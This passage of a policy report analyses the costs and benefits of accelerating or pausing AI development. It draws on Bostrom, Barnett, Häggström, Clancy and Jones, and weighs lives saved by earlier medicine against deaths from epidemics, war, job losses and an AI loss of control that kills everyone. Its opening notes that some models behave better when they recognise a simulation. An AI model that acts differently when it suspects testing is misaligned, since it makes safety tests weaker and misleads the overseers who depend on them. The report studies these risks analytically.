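The tests are weak, though. A system with a 20 per cent risk would pass three tests in a row about half the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk about three-quarters of the time. Real tests may be even weaker, since some of today's models behave better when they recognise a simulation.

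### What happens with the actual death rate?

The 2.5 per cent annual mortality hazard in Bostrom's model is more than three times the actual death rate, which is about 0.76 per cent based on his own figure for daily deaths. Among 8.2 billion people, a 2.5 per cent hazard would mean 205 million deaths a year.

The gap arises because the model gives everyone the same risk of death each year, whatever their age. The world's population is fairly young and most of its deaths are decades away, so a constant rate can match either the 40 years that people have left on average or the number who will die soon, but not both. The 40-year average is the right input for the choice between now and never, so the 97 per cent is unaffected, but the best delay depends on how many people die during the wait.

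This point seems to be missing from the published replies, including the long discussion under the online version of the paper. The calculations below are new and are not Bostrom's.

If we put an annual death rate of 0.76 per cent into his formula and change nothing else, the best delay starting from a 20 per cent risk is about 11 years instead of eight months. That overstates the delay a little, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. A constant rate of 0.76 per cent would mean that they live another 130 years on average. If deaths keep increasing at the recent pace, about 65 million of the 7.6 billion still alive will die in the tenth year, a rate of 0.86 per cent.

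The rule for when to launch still holds if we replace m0 with the death rate in the year of the launch. At a death rate of 0.86 per cent, the launch threshold is a risk of about 7 per cent, and a risk that starts at 20 per cent falls to that level after ten years.

Whether launching now or waiting leads to fewer expected deaths depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Launching now at a 20 per cent risk causes 1.64 billion expected deaths. If the world waits ten years, about 620 million of the people now alive die in the meantime, and a 7 per cent risk to the other 7.6 billion adds about 530 million expected deaths. The total is 1.15 billion, so waiting is better. At Bostrom's death rate, 1.8 billion people would die during the wait and the total would be about 2.3 billion, so launching now would be better.

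| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay in Bostrom's basic model | Best delay with actual death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | About 2 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | About 10 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | About 4 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | About 13 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | About 17 years |

The best delay is longer in every row except the first, where the risk is already low enough to launch. The difference is largest when safety work is slow, because more people die during a long wait.

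The correction matters less in the versions with more factors. With a 3 per cent discount rate, life twice as good after the launch and a 20 per cent risk, using actual death rates lengthens the delay from zero to only about 2.4 years. In that version, the main harm of waiting is that people miss out on a better life, so the argument for hurrying no longer rests mainly on deaths.

Choosing the wrong date also loses only about a tenth or less of the expected years, even when the dates are about ten years apart. With actual death rates, a ten-year wait gives the average person about 1,210 expected years, compared with 1,120 for launching at once. In Bostrom's version, the reader who re-ran the model found that waiting 11 years instead of eight months lowers life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years. The losses are small because most people live to see the launch on either date and it probably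 succeeds.

Actual death rates also differ between people, and Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5 per cent chance of dying within a year, and by the same rule would gain from an immediate launch if the risk of catastrophe were below about 32 per cent. A 40-year-old facing a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year would do best to wait about 15 years. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best launch date earlier, since they have less to lose and often less time to wait.

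### What the model leaves out in the near term

Almost all of the gain in Bostrom's model comes long after the next ten years. Without AI, about 620 million people now alive, or 7.6 per cent, will die in that time. If we count only lives saved or lost in the decade, even a launch that immediately ended all other deaths would be expected to save more lives than it took only if the probability of catastrophe were below 7.6 per cent. AI that made death rates fall one percentage point a year faster would save about 34 million lives in the decade, and the break-even risk would be about 0.4 per cent.

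The basic model also leaves out wars, misuse and job losses. Adding them would change its answer very little, because it assumes that a successful launch ends almost all deaths, so a year's delay means about 60 million more deaths. To save as many lives by preventing a war that would kill 75 million people, a one-year slowdown would have to lower the chance of that war by about 80 percentage points. On the low estimate of deaths from delayed medicine, a reduction of 0.8 points would be enough, so including these harms could change the answer.

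Bostrom tests what happens if the world becomes more dangerous just before the launch by doubling the death rate from the moment the system is ready. In the five-year scenario with an 80 per cent initial risk, this shortens the best pause from three years to 1.3. He assumes here that launching the system ends the added danger. But if faster development itself makes war or misuse more likely, the resulting deaths are a reason to go more slowly, and the calculation doesn't include them.

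The model also gives every survivor the 1,400 years. If the treatments reached only one person in a hundred and everyone else still had 40 years, the average would be about 54 years and the break-even risk 25 per cent. At one person in a thousand, the break-even risk would be 3 per cent. Some readers also noted that the model omits outcomes other than a cure for ageing or extinction, such as a few powerful people controlling AI and everybody else.

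Another objection is that medicine may improve without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would be a strong reason to wait. He suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, launching in 50 years might be best, because most people could expect to live that long. He also models a world in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 when the system is ready. This lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.1 years in the five-year scenario with a 50 per cent initial risk. But he does not estimate how likely such progress is.

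People have less reason to hurry to superintelligence if they expect weaker AI to bring better medicine. Amodei's forecast of rapid cures is therefore a reason to build the systems that would find them, but it weakens Bostrom's argument for moving quickly from those systems to superintelligence.

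## Does the answer depend on whose lives count?

Bostrom's 2026 model counts only people who are already alive. In a 2003 paper, he concluded that safety matters far more than speed if possible future people count too. The 2026 model starts from a person-affecting view, on which an action is good or bad only because of its effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. The 2003 conclusion starts from an impersonal view, on which the lives of people who might exist also have value, so the loss from extinction would include every life that could have followed as well as the eight billion lives of today.

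### One delay, two verdicts

Barnett would refuse a ten-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. By the reasoning in Bostrom's 2003 paper, he should accept that delay, and even one of ten million years.

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" argues that reducing the risk of never settling the stars matters far more than settling them sooner. It assumes that our region of the universe has about ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people, so every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives. That loss seems to favour speed, but galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could cause now would last for years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of never settling the stars by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

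He added that people with a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed, because those now alive could benefit only if they survived long enough. He develops this point in his 2026 model.

The table gives the cut in extinction risk that would justify a one-year delay. The first three rows divide the deaths caused by the delay by 8.2 billion.

| Whose lives count | What AI does for health | Cut in extinction risk needed |
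|---|---|---|
| People who exist now or will anyway | Prevents 5% of deaths by year ten, counting only that decade | 0.007 to 0.03 points |
| People who exist now or will anyway | Makes death rates fall one point a year faster for fifty years | 0.3 points |
| People who exist now or will anyway | Ends all deaths on arrival | 0.8 points |
| Possible future people too | Any of these | Less than 0.0000001 points |

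Someone who thinks a year of extra safety work would cut extinction risk by half a percentage point should favour waiting on either view, unless they expect AI to prevent almost all deaths as soon as it arrives. The choice of view matters most to people who think a delay would barely change the risk.

### Barnett's case for judging by the living

Barnett argues that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over very long periods. Experts disagree about what a housing rule will do in twenty or thirty years, and nobody would accept a ruinous war for the sake of benefits a billion years away. He would hold AI policy to the same standard.

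One reader replied that some long-run outcomes are easier to guess than others. An observer five million years ago who was told that humans would evolve could not have foreseen cities, but might have guessed that chimpanzees would fare badly. The long-run outcome for a species that goes extinct is even easier to predict, because it has no later history.

Barnett also argues that extinction caused by AI would differ from extinction caused by an asteroid. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would still exist and could build a civilisation and settle the stars. He compares this to the way each human generation dies and leaves the world to people who did not exist before. In his view, the usual case for delay therefore rests on attachment to the human species rather than concern for the far future. The remaining harm is the death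 of eight billion living people, which he weighs against the living people AI could save.

This argument requires a civilisation of AIs to be worth about as much as a human one. Critics object that AIs may have no experiences at all, in which case their civilisation might have no value. Barnett replies that it could also turn out to be worth more, and that without evidence we should suspend judgment. But if someone expected the AI civilisation to be worth even 0.1 per cent less on average, then by the 2003 reasoning a one-percentage-point cut in the risk would still be worth a delay of 10,000 years. To avoid that result, Barnett has to return to his first argument, that nobody can form any expectation about the far future.

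He also points out that any AI capable of killing everyone would be capable of enormous good, such as curing ageing. That is plausible for superintelligence but not for the nearer dangers. A chatbot could coach a novice through making a virus without being able to cure anything, and the virus could spread without going through the clinical trials that delay new treatments.

His conclusion depends on factual claims as well as ethics. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and doubts that delay would reduce the risk, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer mainly through use. He has acknowledged that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

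### Is the gamble a good one for the living?

A footnote to Bostrom's simplest model lets the probability of catastrophe stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader noticed that this makes a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Either way, the average person gets 42 years (3 per cent of 1,400), slightly more than the 40 they have now. In the second case, about 8 billion people die and 250 million survive.

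The reader expects almost everyone to find it horrible to kill 97 per cent of people for certain. The reader thinks a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone should seem even worse to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the 3 per cent who survive the certain killing could have descendants. By the same comparison, launching at a 19 per cent risk, as Bostrom's basic model recommends when safety work is fairly slow, is equivalent to killing about 1.5 billion people for certain.

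Bostrom replied that the model leaves out how the gains and losses are shared. He also thought that killing people chosen by lottery might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers matched. And some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, which would make the certain killing worse. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but also not to judge a launch by average life expectancy alone. The objection has less force for smaller disasters, since few people would see much moral difference between a 1 per cent chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million and 25,000 certain deaths.

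Häggström argues that the model leaves out some of what living people value. It counts their years and well-being, but people also want other things, including a future for their children and for humanity. He guesses that the average person, if asked, would accept less than a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000.

Another critic imagined that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, but it need not be a large loss on a view that counts only the well-being of the living. Barnett answered that people behave as though the distant future matters little to them. They are having fewer children, and in a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people asked in the plainest way did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Both may be right, since people can care about humanity's survival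 without giving up much for it. If their wishes count at all, the person-affecting view comes somewhat closer to the impersonal one.

Häggström also bases his argument only on people alive today. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he calls arguments about people a million years from now an impractical detour when AI threatens to kill everyone by 2030. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing the passenger's family. Bostrom's heart patient has far more to gain from surgery than the passenger has from the jump. Building a superintelligence that ended ageing would be like the surgery, but releasing one more model a few weeks early is more like jumping the bridge.

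The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction from AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 of them. At the pace of early 2026, when a flagship model came out every eight days, 35 releases would take about nine months.

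Bostrom replies to his critics that he analysed one perspective and would not endorse it as the whole truth. He compares it to one party in a parliament, which should influence the result but not decide it alone. He also says that if people became safe individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower pace. Häggström calls the paper's statement of its limits a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies that his results seem to support.

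The defence works for the calculations, since even the paper's title restricts them to existing people. It is weaker for the surgery analogy, which Bostrom recommends without repeating that restriction. He conceded that people may well quote his conclusions without mentioning their limits.

### When extinction is not at stake

The two views nearly agree about the ordinary gains and harms of the next ten years. Both count children who will be born in 2030 whatever happens to AI. A stricter rule that counted only people alive today would leave out about 45 million of the 665 million deaths expected over the decade, or 7 per cent. But those 45 million are young children, and they account for about half of the life-years lost if, as assumed earlier, each child's death loses 70 years and any other death loses five. A slowdown in AI would affect these children less than that share suggests, because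 many of their deaths are already preventable.

Recoverable disasters matter more, relative to extinction, on the person-affecting view than on a long-term view. Someone focused on the next billion years may regard a war that kills 75 million people as a brief setback, provided humanity recovers. Bostrom notes that a large nuclear war or engineered pandemic would be devastating for people now alive even if it did no lasting damage. Anyone who takes his approach therefore has good reason to include war and misuse, which his basic model omits.

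### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, Barnett wrote that if someone blocked a cure for cancer and he then died of the disease, that person would have harmed him. Another reader disagreed, arguing that a patient can sue the factory whose fumes caused a cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before she would have discovered the cure. Barnett replied that a government that forces AI companies to stop is more like a gunman who prevents a surgeon from operating.

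Each comparison fits some slowdowns. Anthropic's decision to postpone its own model resembles the scientist's retirement, since nobody has a right to the company's work. A legal ban is closer to Barnett's example, except that the government would be trying to protect bystanders, as it does when it closes a polluting factory.

This distinction can change the near-term answer. Suppose one death caused by AI counts as much as three deaths that earlier medicine would have prevented. On the low estimate, a one-year slowdown loses 600,000 lives, so it would need to prevent only 200,000 deaths caused by AI to make up for them. Which deaths deserve the extra weight is debatable. A company is more directly responsible for deaths caused by its faulty system than for deaths caused by a terrorist who misuses a sound one, so the case for the higher weight is stronger for accidents than for misuse.

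### Consent

Doctors need a patient's consent before a risky operation. Häggström accepts that this rule can't apply directly to AI, because no large project could go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. He doubts that any country has held such an election.

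*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, and the question was about superintelligence, so the poll is weak evidence of whether people would also want to delay models that might speed up drug trials. Bostrom responds to the objection about consent by arguing that his analysis can inform a choice whoever makes it, just as a patient can consult the odds before deciding on a treatment.

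Consent is most important when extinction is at stake, since nobody could opt out and no later government could reverse the decision. Patients can refuse a new medicine, and regulators can withdraw it. Wars and epidemics are harder to distinguish from extinction, because they also kill people who never consented to the risk. A vote would not fully protect the patients whom a slowdown harms, because people with a rare fatal disease are a small minority and healthy voters could easily choose to wait.

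### The old, the sick and the worst off

Bostrom thinks that poor people, like the old and the sick, have more reason than others to want AI developed quickly. Although poor countries have younger populations, the average person there has fewer years left than the average person in a rich country. Concern for relatives may not change the overall balance much, because grandparents may prefer a safer, later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may prefer an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

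Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Whether this view favours an earlier launch, as Bostrom believes, depends partly on who counts as badly off. If it is people with few years left, the old get extra weight and the launch should come sooner. If we assume people have had a full life by about 70, the young get the extra weight and the best launch date is much later.

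Bostrom rejects the second idea, which he calls the "full cup" view. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The patients' representatives underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

The full-cup view would also lower the near-term figures. Roughly half of the world's deaths now occur after age 70. If AI prevented deaths evenly across ages and only deaths before 70 counted, the loss from a one-year slowdown would fall from 0.6–2.4 million lives to 0.3–1.2 million. Bostrom's evidence from elderly patients is a strong reason not to apply the full adjustment.

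Giving priority to the poor may favour a slower pace over the next ten years, although it favours speed in Bostrom's model. He assumes that a successful launch helps everyone, but new drugs usually reach poor countries late. Suppose a death in a poor country counts twice as much as one elsewhere. If a tenth of the people saved by new AI-designed drugs this decade live in poor countries, and half the victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would, this weighting raises the loss from slower medicine by 10 per cent and the harm of the epidemic by 50 per cent. The difference would be smaller if new medicines reached poor countries faster, or if AI mainly made existing treatments cheaper.

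## What do estimates that count both gains and harms find?

Few researchers have combined the gains and harms of faster progress in a single estimate. The main exceptions are a report on science by Matt Clancy and two papers on AI by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister and economist Andrew Leigh said that economists had largely neglected the risk that the system ends.

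### Faster science and engineered viruses

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether society should want faster science if it will also help terrorists design new viruses. He compares a future in which science continues with one in which it pauses for a year. For each, he adds up the well-being of everyone alive in every later year. The difference between the two totals is the value of one year of science.

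Stopping for a year leaves people about 0.25 per cent poorer in every later year and shortens their life expectancy by about 0.19 years. But it also delays by a year what Clancy calls the time of perils, when small groups become able to make engineered viruses. From then on, everyone has an extra yearly chance, d, of dying in an engineered epidemic.

He introduces the method with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. If the perils begin a year sooner, the child has an extra chance d of dying, and the grandchild would then never be born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. Only the grandchild benefits from the extra year of science, because discoveries spread slowly. It gains 0.125 per cent in lifetime well-being from higher income and 0.261 per cent from a longer life. The gains and losses are equal when

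2d = 0.125% + 0.261%

so the break-even level of d is about 0.2 per cent a year. Clancy's fuller models put it at 0.13 to 0.15 per cent. Among 8.2 billion people, that would mean 11 to 13 million deaths a year, slightly more than the 10 million or so that COVID-19 caused in 2021.

Clancy takes his estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting short-term events, debated with specialists. The table shows what their answers imply, with expected deaths calculated for today's population.

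| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly chance of dying in an engineered epidemic | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Expected deaths a year | 170,000 | 3.2 million |
| Yearly chance that an engineered virus kills everyone | 0.00016% | 0.023% |

Both groups' estimates of d are far below the break-even level, so faster science is worthwhile if we count only the people who would die. Using the experts' forecasts lowers the estimated value of faster science by less than a third.

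Counting the loss of the world's long-run future as a harm of extinction can change the answer. Under the experts' estimates, society should prefer the pause if that future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the world's present well-being. The experts' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction is about 140 times the superforecasters', so under the superforecasters' estimates the future would have to be worth more than 19,000 to 91,000 such years.

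Clancy thinks the superforecasters are probably right. Participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Those most worried about AI also rated natural disasters, such as asteroid strikes, 14 times as likely as the least worried did, which suggests they are pessimistic in general. In an older study, experts' middle estimates implied nearly three biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but there was apparently only one.

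This evidence is thin, and only 14 biosecurity experts took part in the tournament. Between the virology test and the novice trial, both kinds of forecaster have since overestimated AI once and underestimated it once. Clancy thinks there is about a 6 per cent chance that extinction risk makes faster science a mistake. He accepts that this could still decide the matter if the loss were large enough, but he doesn't trust his model enough to multiply the two.

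Clancy left out the risks of AI itself. In one of his scenarios, scientists have already published everything terrorists need to know, and they lack only better AI to help them use it. Slowing AI could then postpone the danger, but pausing science would not.

Clancy's favourable verdict also depends on the long run. He assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person, while the perils begin after about 15 years. So for nearly six decades after the perils begin, the extra year of science brings only harm. If AI shortens those delays, the benefits would come sooner, but his result can't show that faster progress saves lives within ten years.

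### Growth against extinction

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) examines how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for very rapid growth. The figures here come from the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023).

In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year it runs. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times what that person consumes in a year. Running AI for another year is worth the risk as long as this multiple is below the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10 in this case. As people get richer, they value life more relative to consumption, so the multiple eventually passes 10 and they should stop running AI.

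How soon people should stop running the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call risk aversion and measure with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57 per cent more consumption and a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start.

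A second model treats extinction as a single gamble when AI arrives. With δ as the chance of extinction and U as expected well-being, AI is worth developing if

(1 − δ) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

The table gives the highest acceptable risk.

| Risk aversion (γ) | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

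When γ is above 1, consumption can raise well-being only up to a ceiling. If γ is 2, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only to about 7 per cent. Longer life has no such ceiling in the model, and it offsets the risk of extinction directly because both change a person's chance of being alive.

Jones assumes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. If AI instead permanently cut the death rate by a tenth, his equations would give an acceptable existential risk of about 10 per cent rather than 29 per cent when γ, the measure of risk aversion, is 2. His result therefore supports taking large risks only if AI improves health far more than anyone has yet shown.

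Like Bostrom's simplest calculation, Jones's model compares having AI with never having it. His equations can also be applied to a one-year delay, in which people live one more ordinary year before facing AI's benefits and risks. With γ at 2, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 0.2 percentage points when AI only speeds up growth, or about 0.6 points when it also halves the death rate. Both figures are this report's calculations, not Jones's.

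*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an essay by Tom Houlden for the effective altruism community, also applies the model to pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the essay's code, which had returned pause lengths that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some cases.

Jones finds that if AI halves the death rate and later generations count almost as much as the present one, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because everyone born later lives longer too. This again assumes that the alternative is never having AI. If AI came one year later, nearly all of those people would still live longer.

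### What is a one-point risk worth?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person of about $85,000.

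The United States made a sacrifice on a similar scale during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount, but the response shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk well below 1 per cent.

How much to spend on safety also depends on how much the spending reduces risk. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1 per cent, safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, even if future generations count for nothing. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. In a third of them it is zero, mostly because the risk is tiny or money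 does little to reduce it.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify preventing catastrophes without appealing to the distant future.

Jones's price can also be used to compare risk with income. Furman's estimate of the AI boom's gain so far, including higher share prices, comes to about $600 for each American. At $10 million a life, that gain would offset a rise of only 0.006 percentage points in a person's chance of dying. Unless growth is very rapid, the case for speed must depend mainly on the lives it saves. One drawback of counting in dollars is that it gives less weight to deaths in poor countries, where people can afford to pay much less to avoid a risk.

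### Estimates from 2026

The 2026 studies use more detailed models of AI, but none measures the effects of medicine, jobs, misuse, war and extinction in the same unit. Bostrom weighs deaths during a delay against the risk of a catastrophe and leaves out the smaller harms.

Gan treats the risk of catastrophe separately from customers' loss of AI services. In the most cautious scenario, customers lose 13 per cent of those services over five years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario mainly assumes, a lab can do about seven and a half months of safety work first and stay within the same limits on risk and delay, while customers lose only 4.1 per cent.

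If AI services were worth a tenth of US output, or $8,500 a person each year, losing 13 per cent of them for five years would cost each American about $5,500. At Jones's value of life, that is worth paying to cut the chance of death by 0.055 percentage points. In Gan's scenario, the safety work cuts it by 67 points, so the work would be worth its cost even if it were a thousand times less effective than Gan supposes.

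*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies' choices and finds that, when the market is large enough, they race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. If the model is right, the fact that companies are racing is not evidence that the gains outweigh the harms.

In 2026, Clancy returned to the subject with *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, which estimates the value of a small, one-off rise in the rate of progress but counts only the gains.

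### A ledger for one year of acceleration

The table below combines the estimates for each kind of gain and harm, assuming that frontier AI advances a year faster. It shows expected deaths over the next ten years. The true number could be below the low figure or above the high one.

| Effect of one year's acceleration | Low | High | Data or judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier medicine | 0.6 million lives saved | 6 million lives saved | Data on deaths, judgment on AI's effect |
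| Job losses | 0 deaths | 0.3 million deaths | Data on deaths after layoffs, judgment on the number of layoffs |
| Suicides linked to chatbots | 0 deaths | 7,000 deaths | Data on users and suicide rates, judgment on the effect |
| Engineered epidemics | 2,500 deaths | 3.2 million deaths | Judgment |
| War between great powers | 0 deaths | 0.75 million deaths | Data on past wars, judgment on the effect of pace |
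| Loss of control that kills everyone | 0 deaths | 82 million deaths | Judgment |

The low figure for medicine is the earlier low estimate for a one-year slowdown. The high figure comes from the case where AI makes death rates fall one point a year faster.

The high figure for jobs is the difference between spreading job losses over fifteen years and compressing them into three, scaled up to the roughly 600 million workers in richer countries. Accelerating AI by one year would compress the losses much less. The high figure for chatbots is the full ten years of extra deaths estimated earlier, all attributed to the acceleration.

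For epidemics, the low figure assumes that safeguards speed up along with AI. The high figure uses the risk that Clancy's biosecurity experts gave, and assumes that AI causes the danger and that acceleration adds one year of exposure to it. More than half of the expected deaths in the high figure come from the chance that a virus kills everyone. For war, the high figure assumes that acceleration adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a war that kills 75 million people. Some researchers think faster AI would make war less likely, in which case this entry should be a gain.

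The last row depends on how much one more year of safety work would lower the risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that it would lower the risk by about one percentage point, from a starting level of 50 per cent. Among 8.2 billion people, a one-point reduction would prevent 82 million expected deaths. Gan's assumption that a twelve-month pause would lower the risk by 35 points implies 2.9 billion. The row's low figure reflects Barnett's view that delay would hardly reduce the risk.

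Without the last row, the high figures for the harms add up to about 4.3 million deaths. If those figures and the high figure for medicine are right, acceleration saves about 1.7 million lives on balance. With the low figure for medicine, it causes about 3.7 million more deaths than it prevents. If all the harms are at their low figures, acceleration saves nearly all of the 0.6 million to 6 million lives estimated for medicine.

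If McAleese's guess in the last row is right, acceleration loses more lives than it saves even if AI ends all deaths as soon as it arrives, because only 63 million people die each year.

The effects that researchers can measure best matter least to the overall answer. Better payroll records would narrow the estimate for jobs, but that effect is too small to change the answer unless the others nearly cancel out. Trials of AI-designed drugs will narrow the estimate for medicine over the next several years. No experiment can directly measure how the pace of AI development affects the chance of war or extinction, so those estimates will still depend on judgment.

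### What would cancel a gain of 6 million lives?

People who distrust these probabilities can instead ask how much extra risk would cancel the gain from medicine.

| Event that acceleration makes more likely | Extra risk that cancels 0.6 million lives | Extra risk that cancels 6 million lives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0.007 percentage points | 0.07 points |
| A war that kills 100 million | 0.6 points | 6 points |
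| An epidemic that kills 2.5 million | 24 points | Impossible |

A 6-point rise in the risk of war would be more than twice the 2.4 per cent risk that nuclear experts implied for a whole decade. Job losses alone could not plausibly offset 6 million lives saved, because that would take 500 to 860 million dismissals, roughly the whole workforce of the richer countries.

A reduction of 0.07 percentage points in the risk of extinction is about one chance in 1,400. Whether a year's delay could achieve that depends on how large the risk is to begin with. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. If that is right, the extra year would have to remove only about 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of the risk. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the year would have to remove about 70 per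 cent of it, which is much harder to believe.

### The same comparison in life-years

To convert the counts of lives saved and lost into life-years, suppose that each person medicine saves gains ten years. That is roughly the average if, as assumed earlier, a young child gains 70 years and anyone else gains five. Suppose too that each worker who dies after a layoff loses 30 years and each other victim loses 40, the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today.

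| Effect of one year's acceleration | Low (life-years) | High (life-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier medicine | 6 million gained | 60 million gained |
| Job losses | 0 | 9 million lost |
| Suicides linked to chatbots | 0 | 0.3 million lost |
| Engineered epidemics | 0.1 million lost | 130 million lost |
| War between great powers | 0 | 30 million lost |
| Loss of control that kills everyone | 0 | 3.3 billion lost |

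In life-years, the high figures for harms other than loss of control add up to about 170 million, nearly three times the high figure for medicine, although in lives they add up to less than the gain. When harms and gains are counted in life-years, the extra risk that would cancel out 6 million saved lives also falls by three-quarters, to about 0.02 percentage points for extinction and 1.5 percentage points for a war that kills 100 million people.

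This result depends partly on two assumptions, that each victim of an epidemic would lose 40 years of life and that the people AI saved would gain fewer. If an epidemic mostly killed old people, as COVID-19 did, its victims would lose far fewer than 40 years each. And if AI slowed ageing, the people it saved could gain 40 years or more, and the comparison in life-years would be similar to the one in lives.

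Counting life-years also captures the harm of a catastrophe that comes sooner but is no more likely. If a catastrophe that kills everyone has a 5 per cent chance of happening whatever the pace of AI development, bringing it forward by a year loses an expected 410 million life-years (5 per cent of 8.2 billion), almost seven times the gain from medicine in the high case.

On this count, the gain equals the loss when the chance of catastrophe is about 0.7 per cent, even if the extra year does nothing to make AI safer. A longer horizon favours speed more, because counting the 25 million lives (250 million life-years) that medicine might save over fifty years raises the break-even chance to about 3 per cent.
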